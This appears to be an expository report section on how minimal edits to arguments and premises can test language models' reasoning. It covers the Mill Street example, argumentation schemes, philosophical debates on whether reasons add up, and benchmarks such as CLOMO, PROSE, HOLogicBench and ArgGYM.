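Niven and Kao removed most of the cue by mirroring the dataset. They added a copy of each item with the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. One original item argues that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The copy claims that Google is a harmful monopoly, and its correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is correct once and wrong once, so a model can't identify the correct one from its wording alone. BERT's best score on the mirrored test set was 53%.

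BERT's scores are out of date, and Llama-3.3-70b did far better at the same kind of choice in *ArgBench*. But mirroring still works as a check on any set of edits in which one kind of word tends to go with one answer. A tester who changes an unstated assumption should also compare two versions of the argument, one with a favourable assumption written in and one with an unfavourable assumption. The original contains neither, so comparing it with an edited version would mix the effect of the assumption with the effect of mentioning the subject at all.

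### Rewriting an argument to fit a different premise

In *CLOMO*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2023) asked a model to edit an argument so that a premise would relate to it in a specified way, rather than giving the model an edited argument and asking what follows. The model receives an argument and two premises, the first of which has a given relation to the argument. Without adding statements, the model must change the argument so that the second premise has this relation and the first no longer does.

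A premise can relate to an argument in four ways. It can be a necessary assumption (the argument fails without it), be a sufficient assumption (adding it is enough to establish the conclusion), strengthen the argument, or weaken it. Of the dataset's 1,000 items, 385 concern necessary assumptions, 66 sufficient assumptions, 187 strengthening and 362 weakening. The arguments come from multiple-choice questions in the admission test for American law schools. Premise 1 is the right answer to the original question, and Premise 2 is a wrong answer that an annotator chose before rewriting the argument to fit it.

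One item concerns an imaginary country, Baurisia, where people are eating more meat as they grow richer. Producing meat takes a lot of grain, so the argument's conclusion is that Baurisia will soon import grain. Premise 1, that it is cheaper for Baurisians to import meat, weakens this argument. In the edited argument, the conclusion is that Baurisia will import meat, so Premise 1 no longer weakens it. Premise 2, that people eat about the same amount of meat at every income level, weakens the edited argument because Baurisians may not eat more meat as they grow richer.

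Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the edits. In their formula, a is the original argument, a′ the edited one, p₁ and p₂ are the premises and r is the relation. The term c(r | p, a) is 1 if GPT-4 judges that premise p stands in relation r to argument a, and 0 if not. The score is:

s = c(r | p₁, a) × c(r | p₂, a′) − c(r | p₂, a) × c(r | p₂, a′)

Taking out the common factor gives:

s = c(r | p₂, a′) × [c(r | p₁, a) − c(r | p₂, a)]

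The bracket contains only the original argument, so no edit can change it. The edit affects the score only through c(r | p₂, a′), which measures whether Premise 2 fits the new version. The task also requires that Premise 1 no longer fit, but no term measures this. Multiplying the score by 1 − c(r | p₁, a′) would add that check. The score also doesn't measure how much of the argument the model rewrote.

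The instructions for checking the human-written edits had the same gap, since annotators judged the edited argument only against Premise 2. In one published example, a critic argues that histories reveal more about historians' presuppositions than about what happened. Premise 1, a necessary assumption, is that presuppositions affect which pattern a historian imposes on events. The human edit keeps the conclusion, adds that the patterns are similar, and awkwardly inserts the word "presupposing" into the second sentence. The new argument still seems to need Premise 1.

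Two human experts scored 0.58 on the test, GPT-4 scored 0.475 and GPT-4o scored 0.68. The experts may have failed on fewer than 42% of the items, because if GPT-4 misjudges one of the original pairs, the bracket becomes 0 and even a perfect edit gets no credit. On 50 sampled edits, the kappa between the automatic score and human raters was 0.44, compared with 0.68 between the raters.

These results come from models of 2023 and 2024. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later tested newer models on CLOMO items in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, and GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 0.853 at inferring the outcome of a changed condition. This is a different task, so the score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would rewrite the arguments.

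In one argument, the conclusion is that talking to people keeps the mind sharp in old age, and the evidence is a study in which people with more social contact had better mental skills. Premise 2 is that the study's tests resembled mathematics problems more than conversation. A human editor changed "social contact" to "social conversations" so that the mismatch between conversation and the tests would weaken the argument. GPT-4 mistakenly replaced the crossword puzzles in the argument's opening sentence with sports, which did not make Premise 2 relevant.

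### Finding defeaters with critical questions

A defeater leaves every existing premise in place, so it avoids the odd sentences that negation produces. Thinking of a good defeater is difficult, but argumentation schemes can help. These are common patterns of reasoning that are plausible but open to challenge. Douglas Walton and colleagues catalogued them with critical questions to ask about each. For example, somebody who says "I was fine without sunscreen yesterday, so you don't need it today" is arguing by analogy. The relevant critical questions are whether the weather will be the same and whether the two people have similar skin.

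An unfavourable answer to a critical question is a defeater. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 schemes with their questions, and several fit the Mill Street argument.

| Scheme | Critical question | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Are there important counterexamples? | Takings did not rise in four other cities that closed streets |
| Analogy | Do the cases differ in a way that matters? | Most shops on Mill Street sell furniture |
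| Cause to effect | Is this only a correlation? | Takings rose by about as much on streets that stayed open to cars |
| Positive consequences | Do bad consequences outweigh the good ones? | The bus to the hospital would lose its only route |
| Practical reasoning | Would another action achieve the same goal? | Cheaper parking raised takings by as much in a third city |

The facts about the other cities, the furniture shops and the streets that stayed open all weaken the step from the sales figures to closing the street. The hospital bus doesn't affect that step but gives a separate reason against the closure. It is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a model relies on the sales figures, because a model that ignored them might still change its advice in response to the bus. Any defeater also lengthens the text and draws attention to a new subject, so the neutral edit should add a sentence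 of similar length, such as one about the colour of the barriers.

Language models can propose critical questions, though many are of little use to an editor. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) collects nearly 5,000 questions about 220 passages from debates and online discussions. Some came from Walton's templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61% of the questions useful (the answer could challenge an argument in the passage), 23% unhelpful (valid but unlikely to do so) and the remaining 16% invalid. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.54).

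The researchers then had eleven models write three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, with about 57% of its questions rated useful. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic scoring counted a question as not useful if it matched none of the reference questions. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

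Some of the failures matter more for editing than others. Half the questions from two of the models followed one of two templates, one of which asks what evidence a speaker gives for a claim. Such a question fits almost any argument and suggests no particular defeater. The annotators also had to reject questions that introduced concepts absent from the passage. That rule makes sense for a reader assessing a debate, but a defeater almost always introduces something new, so a question that fails the benchmark for this reason, such as one about furniture, might still lead to a good edit.

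Favero and colleagues, who won a competition that used the same data, had one small model generate questions and another select the best three. In one comparison, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful when the prompts did not mention argumentation schemes and 56.5% when they did. Combining questions from both kinds of prompt raised this to 62.4%, so the schemes seem to work better when they supplement prompts without schemes than when every prompt uses them.

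Selecting the questions was harder than generating them. With eight candidates per passage, 55.9% of randomly selected questions were useful, compared with 59.3% of those the model selected. Selection using the human labels reached 93.5%, so most sets contained three useful questions that the model failed to pick out. An editor can therefore have a model write a long list of candidates, but should choose the defeater themselves.

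## Whether an edited argument has a correct conclusion

After changing "rose" to "fell" in premise (1), an editor has to decide what a reader should conclude. The "correct" conclusion could be the one the edited text supports, the one that is true, the one competent judges would draw, or the one the arguer's own principles require, and in the Mill Street example these can differ.

Someone who asks what the text supports uses only what it says. The edited text includes a reason against the closure (takings fell by about 8% in two nearby cities), a reply to drivers and a line about the budget. On balance, it weakly supports keeping the street open to cars.

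Editing a sentence doesn't change what happened in the two cities, so if closing Mill Street was right before the edit, it still is. A reader who knows the real sales figures and answers "close it" may be right about the street, but has ignored the edit. The editor could instead ask what the city should do if sales really had fallen. Someone then has to decide why they fell. A fall caused by badly designed closures would be a reason for caution on Mill Street, but one caused by a regional recession would be little evidence about the plan.

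A panel of transport planners might still recommend the closure after the edit, perhaps because they expect it to reduce accidents, which the argument never mentions. Their answers are easy to count, but the result depends on who is on the panel.

Suppose the arguer is a councillor who has promised never to support anything that costs local shops money. After the edit, this councillor has to drop the proposal, but a colleague who thinks streets belong to people on foot, whatever the shops earn, can keep supporting it. Consistency with the arguer's principles is a low standard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy points out that someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can lie to strangers without inconsistency.

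If a model reads the edited argument and answers "close the street", its answer is wrong according to the text but right according to this panel. Two testers who haven't agreed on which standard to use could therefore mark the same answer differently.

### Why a single verdict is hard to fix

Even with a standard chosen, several obstacles remain, and some are more serious than others.

Removing a reason leaves a conclusion with less support, but doesn't make it false. If one witness against a suspect turns out to be unreliable, the suspect may still be guilty. Likewise, deleting premise (1) doesn't make the argument's conclusion false. The problem is smaller when the editor negates the premise, and it disappears if the editor asks whether the case has become stronger or weaker, rather than what the city should do.

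Other premises may also be enough to support the conclusion, such as an independent premise about cleaner air. A map of the argument shows these premises before the edit, so they are mainly a problem for editors who skip the map. But a map doesn't include reasons that readers supply themselves, and a reader who cares about clean air may think of it unprompted.

The weights of the reasons are harder to deal with, because arguments rarely state them. Suppose, to keep things simple, that only sales and detours matter. Let s be the percentage rise in takings, w the importance of each percentage point, and c the importance of the detours. The city should close the street if

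w × s > c

The conclusion is correct if s is greater than c/w and incorrect if s is less. If the detours matter as much as a 2% rise in takings, the conclusion is still correct when 8% is changed to 3%, but not when it is changed to 1%. If they matter as much as a 5% rise, both edits make the conclusion incorrect. The text gives s but not w or c.

Even this formula may be too exact. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes a man called Andy who lists the pros and cons of two apartments and decides how heavily each should count. He can do this without numbers or arithmetic. If that is how people weigh reasons, there may be no exact tipping point to find. The difficulty is greatest for small edits. If takings had fallen by 60%, most people who cared about sales at all would be past their tipping point, wherever it was. An editor can also write the weights into the argument as an explicit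 rule, but that makes it a different kind of argument.

Further information can reverse the result again, and no fact is guaranteed to be the last that matters. Suppose that takings fell by 8% after the closures, but by 15% on similar streets that stayed open to cars. The closures now seem to have protected the shops. If we then learn that the open streets each lost a department store that year, the comparison is weak evidence of that.

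This is a serious limit for someone who wants the true answer, but an editor who is asked only what the text supports can declare the list of facts closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that the philosopher Richard Holton suggested something similar for moral rules. On Holton's reading, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie "and that's it", the act is wrong. The added "and that's it" means that, given the facts, no other moral principle overrides this one. An editor can likewise ask what follows from the three premises about Mill Street "and that's it". This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because readers can't set aside everything they know about streets.

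Finally, informed people disagree about values. A shopkeeper and a cyclist could accept every fact about Mill Street and still disagree, because one puts trade first and the other puts safety first. Their disagreement would split a panel, but it wouldn't affect what each person's principles require. Both might also accept that a fall in takings weakens the case for closure, even if it changes only the shopkeeper's verdict.

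Most of these obstacles make it hard to judge whether an edited argument's conclusion is correct, but the editor can still predict whether an edit makes the conclusion more or less likely to be correct. Moral philosophers have been making minimal edits to cases for decades, and a long dispute among them raises doubts about that prediction too.

### The bathtub cases and the additive assumption

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels attacked the view that killing a patient is worse than letting a patient die. He described two men, Smith and Jones, who each set out to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his cousin unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels expected readers to judge Smith no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If typical killings are worse, other factors, such as motive, must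 explain why.

The argument works only if the cases differ in nothing else and readers judge them alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes challenges to both conditions. Scott Hill argued that the cases also differ in the options available, which an editor would call an off-target change. Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill added a third case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judged this worse than what Smith or Jones did.

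Frances Kamm doubted that we really judge Smith and Jones alike. Suppose that killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life. Kamm thinks we could permissibly kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones.

Warren Quinn thought the pair addresses the wrong question. In his view, doing harm needs much more justification than allowing it, but the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. He compared this to break-ins. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. An editor can make the same mistake by asking "Is this conclusion acceptable?" when the edited premise affects only how much evidence the conclusion needs.

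Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacks a different step, from the pair to the general claim. Rachels's inference assumes that if a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. According to Kagan, this in turn assumes that the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each factor contributes separately. Let k be the contribution of killing, l that of letting die, and r(c) the total contribution of everything else in circumstances c. Then

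status of killing in c = k + r(c)

status of letting die in c = l + r(c)

The difference is k − l in all circumstances. If it is zero in the bathtub, it is zero everywhere, so a single pair is enough to tell whether it is zero.

Kagan's counterexample is a pair of cases that supports the opposite conclusion. For instance, a driver who is late for a flight runs over a stranger because stopping would take too long. In a second version, the driver passes a stranger who is already dying by the road, for the same reason. Most people would find the first version far worse, although the motive and the death are the same. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair shows that killing is worse than letting die. The reasoning is either valid for both pairs or invalid for both, and if it is valid, killing is both worse and not worse than letting die.

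One can keep the inference by rejecting one of the intuitions. Hill notes in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that matched cases have produced opposite intuitions about killing, so at least one must be mistaken. Each side therefore offers an explanation of why the other side's cases mislead people. This saves the method, but the answer then depends on which explanation is better, not just on the pairs.

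Kagan also asks why moral factors should combine by addition, rather than by multiplication or in some other way. The question matters for ordinary arguments because joint premises behave more like factors in a product. The rise in takings elsewhere supports closing Mill Street only to the extent that the shops are similar. A rough model multiplies the size of the rise by a similarity score between 0 and 1. Cutting the rise from 8% to 1% removes most of the support if the score is 1, but changes nothing if the score is 0 because every shop on Mill Street sells furniture. An editor who tested only the furniture version would wrongly conclude that takings never matter.

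### Reasons that change sides

Kagan's objection allows a factor to matter in one pair of cases and make no difference in another. Dancy goes further and argues that a factor that is a reason for something in one case can be a reason against it in another. This view, called holism about reasons, is the main argument for moral particularism, which holds that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on principles.

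In one of Dancy's examples, something's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Your belief about the drug reverses the original reason rather than outweighing it. Dancy also gives examples about action. That something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. A promise is usually a reason to do what you promised, but it may not be if you have promised not to keep your next three promises.

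The rise in sales could also be a reason against closing the street. Suppose the council mainly wants to keep rents low enough for small shops to survive, and landlords raise rents when takings go up. Changing "rose" to "fell" would then strengthen the case for the closure, and an editor who had written "weaker" would be wrong.

Holism also threatens a common way of arguing from one case to another. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine gives the example that if we admire conventional marriage because it reflects long-term mutual commitment, we should admire the same commitment in gay relationships. The argument works if commitment counts the same way in both cases, but on Dancy's view we have to look at the second case to find out whether it does. A feature that mattered in one case may well matter in a similar one, and people can use such comparisons to defend their judgements, but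 not to prove them.

Some of Dancy's critics would include the context in the reason itself. The full reason for keeping a promise might then be that you made it, that nobody forced you, and that what you promised isn't immoral. Dancy answers that only the promise counts in favour of acting, and that the other conditions merely enable it to count. On either view, the effect of "takings fell" depends on conditions such as what the council wants, so an editor should write those conditions down and doesn't have to choose between the views.

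Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate, meaning that they depend on deeper ones. Sales figures, for example, matter only because of what they mean for people's livelihoods and the life of the street. Crisp adds that some reasons are hard to see as variable. If an action causes suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, that always seems to count against it. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a middle position on which some considerations vary in direction and others never do.

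Berker objects that the full particularist view leaves the word "reason" without a clear meaning. On this view, no finite rule determines which facts are reasons, and none determines how reasons combine. Berker compares this to a physics in which the force between two bodies could depend on every other body present, and no general formula gave the total force. In such a physics, it would be unclear what "the force of this body on that one" meant. Similarly, if both claims were true, it would be unclear what it meant to call premise (1) a reason for closing the street.

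Some particularists allow a weaker kind of generality by treating certain reasons as defaults. Pain, for example, is bad by default, and only exceptions need special explanation. Without a distinction like this, pain would be no more important as a reason than any trivial fact that could become one in the right setting. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing the distinction are implausible or don't solve this problem. An editor may only need to use defaults as rules of thumb. People who want shops to do well usually treat falling sales as a reason against a closure, so that is a sensible first guess about a new argument.

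### Whether reasons add up after all

Additivity has defenders because it fits the experience of being pulled in two directions, and because it explains why matched cases should work. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states the model precisely before criticising it. Each factor x is 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and each has a weight w. With two factors, a person should act if

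w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

Keeling discusses an example from John Horty in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of these. If we add the weights of the factors that are present and subtract the weights of those that are absent, the sum is w₁ + w₂ with both heat and rain, and −w₁ − w₂ with neither. Both sums must be above zero to give the right answer, but each is the negative of the other, so no weights fit the example.

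A defender of additivity can reply that it applies to ultimate reasons such as discomfort, and that heat and rain matter only because of the discomfort they cause. Keeling accepts that this kind of reply may work. But it helps little in editing arguments, because most premises state reasons that aren't ultimate. A sales figure, for example, matters for the sake of something else, and the defender has conceded that the effects of such reasons may not be additive. Another defence restricts additivity to comparable reasons, so the editor would first have to show that sales and clean air are comparable.

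Keeling's own objection concerns more ordinary cases, where either of two reasons is enough or both are needed. When only one reason is present, the sum is either w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁. These can't both be above zero, so the model can't represent a case where either reason is enough. Changing the rule from "above zero" to "zero or more" solves that problem, since equal weights make both sums zero. But then the model can't represent a case where both reasons are needed, because both sums would have to be below zero.

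Keeling argues that no plausible modification avoids the dilemma. But the arithmetic changes if a third consideration stays fixed. With weights of 1, a fixed consideration of weight 1 against acting makes both reasons necessary, and a fixed consideration of the same weight in favour makes either reason sufficient. Real arguments usually have fixed considerations, like the detours on Mill Street, so a weighted sum can describe many of them. The editor still has to know what those considerations are to predict what an edit will do.

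Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that much of this dispute rests on a poor definition. Take the view, often credited to Kant, that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. Let v stand for the value of a state of affairs. The view seems to contradict additivity if additivity means

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

But this definition is absurd. "X and X" is just X, so it implies v(X) = 2v(X), which makes everything worth zero. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. In Brown's framework, a proposition includes whatever it entails. "Virtuous" and "happy" overlap because each entails "virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. Brown's corrected definition adds only the part of Y that doesn't overlap with X:

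v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

Additivity defined this way is compatible with any ranking of complete possibilities. To illustrate Kant's view, Brown gives a virtuous and happy person a value of 6, a virtuous and unhappy one 4, a vicious and unhappy one 2, and a vicious and happy one 0. Each possibility rules out the other three, so its smallest parts are the denials of those three. Brown's general formula gives the denials of the four possibilities, in the same order, values of −2, 0, 2 and 4. The value of a virtuous and happy person is then 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the other three sums also match the assigned values. Happiness still adds 2 for a virtuous person and subtracts 2 for a vicious one, so properly defined additivity does not support the step from one matched pair to another.

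One might object that this works backwards, since the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole. Brown replies that the explanatory view is a different and implausible claim, because the smallest parts contain the least information. Brown argues that additivity has real force only when parts can exist on their own. A painter can cut a painting into quarters and hang one of them, so we can ask whether the quarters' values add up to the value of the whole. But happiness can't exist on its own, because anyone who is happy is also either virtuous or not.

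Brown's argument is about value rather than evidence, but premises here are more like happiness than like pieces of a painting, because they can't be true in isolation. Takings can't fall without the shops being of some kind and the fall having some cause. There may be no answer to how much "takings fell" supports the conclusion by itself, so an editor would do better to compare the whole edited case with the whole original.

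Despite these objections, we can still learn about a single pair of cases by comparing them. If Smith is no worse than Jones, then killing is not always worse than letting die when all else is equal. If the driver who runs over a stranger is worse than the one who drives past, then the difference between killing and letting die sometimes matters. Each pair refutes a claim about all cases without establishing the opposite claim. That is often enough for an editor, who may only want to know whether a model used the sales figures in this argument. Kagan's objection applies if the editor then concludes that the model uses, or ignores, sales figures in general.

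### What an editor can write down

The positions allow different expected results for the change from "rose" to "fell".

| Position | Expected result for Mill Street |
|---|---|
| Stated reasons add up | The case for closure loses support, by the same amount as in any other argument with this change |
| Only ultimate reasons add up | The case loses support if lower takings would leave people worse off |
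| Kagan | The case loses support in this argument, with its other premises; the size of the effect elsewhere is no guide |
| Some reasons have a default direction | The case loses support unless something in the text reverses the effect |
| Dancy | The case loses support, given that this council wants its shops to earn more |
| Brown | The edited case as a whole is weaker than the original; the sales figure gets no value of its own |

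None of the entries is a plain "close it" or "keep it open". Even someone who believes that all reasons add up needs to know their weights to reach a verdict, and the argument doesn't include them. An editor who wants a yes or no has to get it from another source, such as a panel's vote, the arguer's stated principles or a rule written into the text.

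## Fixing the expected result with explicit rules or with a direction

Suppose the Mill Street argument included a rule: "The city closes a street to cars if sales rose by at least 5% after similar closures nearby, and otherwise keeps it open." Changing the rise from 8% to 3% would then reverse the conclusion, but changing it to 6% would not. The rule specifies how much sales matter, which the original argument leaves open, so an editor can write down the expected conclusion before the test. Without the rule, the editor can still predict that a smaller rise weakens the case for closure. Researchers have built tests using both kinds of expected result.

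### Cases that come with their rules

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,379 law and finance cases in which the question includes the rules. The law cases use ten legal codes of 26 to 32 rules each, five based loosely on Chinese criminal law and five invented. The finance cases use a Chinese university's rules for reimbursing expenses. Many questions are about the rules themselves, such as which of two conflicting provisions takes priority.

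To establish the answers, the researchers translated the rules and facts into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). GPT-5.3 drafted the translation and people corrected it.

The researchers then edited 250 of the cases in two ways, each time changing one fact and leaving the rules alone. A decisive edit changes the correct answer, and a control edit (a "neutral edit" in this report) keeps it. For decisive edits, they listed the valid ways of deriving the original answer and considered only facts that appear in all of them. This avoids the problem of independent reasons, where removing one leaves another that is enough to support the answer. Formal checks confirmed that all 250 edits of each kind had the intended effect.

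| Result (% of cases) | MiniMax-M3, thinking | MiniMax-M3, no thinking | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case right | 58.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| Decisive edit right | 62.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Decisive edit right, when the original was right | 87.0 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| Answer changed or missing after the control edit | 23.6 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| All three versions right | 47.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

With thinking switched on, MiniMax-M3 did well on the decisive edits to cases it had already solved, but it changed its answer, or gave none, after almost a quarter of the control edits. It got all three versions right in fewer than half of the cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because MiniMax-M3 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts. Asking the unedited question twice would show how often its answer changes by chance. Chance is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.3-Flash,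 which ran at the least random setting and did about as badly on the control edits.

### Legal cases with known outcomes

Lawyers can also fix the expected result without translating anything into logic. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one version establish the charge, and the other version changes one legal condition so that they no longer do. The edit may remove an element of the offence, add a justification such as self-defence, or make the defendant too young to be responsible.

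A language model planned and wrote the edits, and an automatic check left 12,564 candidate pairs. Two law students independently judged each pair, and a law professor decided the 1,492 on which they disagreed. The reviewers discarded 1,086 pairs. They rejected some because the edit left another act that was enough for the charge. For example, if a defendant attacked two people, self-defence against one doesn't excuse the attack on the other.

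The students agreed on 88% of the pairs, only slightly more than expected by chance. The reviewers kept about 91% of the pairs, and two people who each approved 91% at random would agree about 84% of the time.

Even when the expected result is correct, a model can still guess it from the wording. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B scored almost 99% on new pairs. Wang and colleagues then tested it on cases from two other collections, after removing evidence from the cases instead of changing a legal condition. The model still accepted the charge in about 95% of the cases where too little evidence remained. It may have learned to look for an added excuse, much as BERT learned to look for "not" in the warrants.

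Court records are another source of known outcomes. In *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, an October 2026 audit, Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they name. They gave a model the facts of a human-rights case and asked whether those facts showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life. Then they asked about the same facts under Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment.

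An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the facts may violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases where the court had found a violation of exactly one article, so a model that applies both correctly must change its verdict. They did the same with the subject areas of US Supreme Court cases and with obligations in confidentiality agreements.

The confidentiality agreements gave the clearest result. Models changed their verdict on 43.3% to 50.0% of all 30 agreements, and on 50.0% to 66.7% of the 12 where the right answers differ. A perfect model would have changed its verdict on all 12. For the human-rights and Supreme Court cases, restricting the sample in the same way raised the rate for only three of the five models tested.

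Rewording the human-rights question while keeping the same article changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, whereas swapping the article in the full sample changed between 31.0% and 58.6%. The article therefore seems to matter, though the samples are so small that many of the estimates are uncertain by ten percentage points or more in either direction.

The swap also has a built-in off-target change, because it changes the question from privacy to torture as well as changing the authority. A model that keeps its verdict may have misjudged one of the articles rather than ignored it.

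Another of the audit's edits changed less than the article swap. In excerpts from US court decisions, the researchers replaced only the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". Models then chose a different holding in at most 21.7% of cases. But this edit has no expected result, since the rest of the excerpt may be enough to identify the right holding without the name.

### Editing an argument until the other side wins

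In the tests so far, an editor changes something and the model works out what follows. Some tasks in *ArgGYM* reverse this, giving the model a result and asking for an edit that produces it. The model receives a small symbolic theory made up of premises, rules and preferences between them. Strict rules hold without exception, while defeasible rules can fail. In one task, the model must add something that makes the opposing claim win, without adding a strict rule.

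A program then rebuilds all the arguments, works out which attacks succeed and checks whether the opposing claim is now accepted. Any addition that works can pass without matching a stored solution, provided it is at most twice the size of the smallest recorded one.

To make the opposing claim win, a model has to defeat the original argument and also supply a reason for the opposing claim. On Mill Street, the fact that most shops sell furniture undercuts the argument from sales, but it isn't a reason to keep the street open. The model would also have to add such a reason, for example that fire engines need the road.

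The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded in 86.7% of these tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B in 20.8%. In a second version that also allowed strict rules, Gemini's success rate fell to 60.0% and Qwen3.5-9B's rose to 44.2%. Strict rules make shorter solutions possible, which lowers the size limit, so some of Gemini's failures may be additions that worked but were too long.

*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines "minimal" by the number of changed verdicts rather than the size of the added material. Abstract argumentation represents only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. A labelling gives each argument a verdict of "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided". An argument is in when all its attackers are out, and out when at least one attacker is in. Often several labellings satisfy these conditions.

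The distance δ between two labellings is the number of arguments they mark differently. If L is the current labelling and g is the argument whose status should change (the goal argument), the minimal change is a labelling L′ such that:

L′(g) ≠ L(g), and no permitted L″ with L″(g) ≠ L(g) has δ(L, L″) < δ(L, L′)

L′ is the nearest permitted labelling that gives g a different status. Alfano and colleagues illustrate this with a menu. Fish and meat attack each other, so do white wine and red wine, and meat attacks white wine. The possible menus are fish with white, fish with red, and meat with red. Suppose the chef proposes meat with red, but the customer eats fish and not meat. Switching to fish with red changes only the labels of meat and fish, while switching to fish with white changes all four labels, so fish with red is the nearest alternative.

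The chef's task differs somewhat from that of an editor of arguments, because the chef only moves to another acceptable menu and leaves the attacks between the dishes unchanged. Most of ArgGYM's tasks use a stricter standard of acceptance that allows only one labelling, so changing a claim's status requires changing the theory itself.

An editor can count the other statements an edit affects as well as the words it changes. If two edits both overturn a conclusion, the one that affects fewer other statements is easier to interpret.

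### What the certainty depends on

Isabelle can prove that an answer follows from the formal rules, but not that those rules match the meaning of the text. In the expense cases, for instance, a required document that the text doesn't mention counts as missing, though an ordinary reader might assume the writer just didn't bother to list it.

Such mismatches affect results. Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra examine 52 pairs of answers in which a model was right with thinking and wrong without it, or the reverse. It attributed 14 of these differences to how the task was specified or scored. The researchers picked the pairs deliberately, so 14 out of 52 is not an overall error rate.

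The expected result also depends on the choice of formal system. A second, independently written program reproduced ArgGYM's results almost exactly, so programming errors are not the main worry. But *ArgGYM* uses two standard methods of comparing conflicting arguments, which can give different results. The last-link method compares the final defeasible steps of each argument, while the weakest-link method compares their weakest parts. An argument that starts from a poor survey and ends with a strong rule may therefore win by the first method and lose by the second. Both methods are defensible, and people arguing about a street don't say which one they are using.

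The 5% rule for Mill Street has the same limitation. It makes the expected result certain, but the test then measures whether a model can apply the rule rather than how it weighs sales against other factors when nobody tells it how.

### Claiming only a direction

The alternative is to leave the argument as it is and predict only whether an edit makes the conclusion more or less likely. The best-known collection of these direction labels comes from *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020). Each item has a hypothesis, usually a premise, and an update, which is new information consistent with the premise. An update is a weakener if it would make a person find the hypothesis less likely, and a strengthener if it would make them find it more likely. For example, if a drinking glass fell, it probably broke, but learning that it fell onto a pile of laundry weakens that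 conclusion.

The collection also covers nearly 10,000 social norms, with about 96,000 updates. The writers continued a norm with "especially if" or "unless". For example, the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses becomes stronger if they have asked you to chip in, and weaker if you are not financially stable enough to help. The writers were not allowed simply to negate the norm, so the weakeners resemble the defeaters an editor might add to an argument.

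Three other people then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.69 for social norms, 0.62 for descriptions of scenes and 0.67 for everyday events. For norms, the raters confirmed the intended direction of 90.1% of the strengtheners and 84.6% of the weakeners. They judged only 1.8% of the strengtheners and 3.6% of the weakeners to have the opposite effect, and they disagreed with each other on most of the rest.

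People agreed at least as much about norms as about facts, which is encouraging. But the writers were trying to produce clear cases. When an editor changes a premise for some other reason, such as to test a model's explanation, the direction of the edit may be much less obvious. The raters also agreed only about the effect of the update, and they may have disagreed about whether you should help with the funeral at all.

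Direction labels are easy to guess. With two options, chance accuracy is about 50%, but a small 2019 model reached 71.6% when given only the updates to the norms, without the norms themselves. Given both, it scored 86.2%, close to the human figure of 87.6%. A tester should therefore check how well a model does with the update alone. Adding a third option, "no effect", also helps, because a model that can choose only between stronger and weaker can't indicate that an edit doesn't matter.

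Small differences in wording can change the right label. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), people rewrote updates to norms without changing the updates' effect. One norm is that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and the update is that you are too lazy to get out of bed. "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed" was an acceptable rewrite, but a version in which you feel sick was not, because illness is a good reason to cancel.

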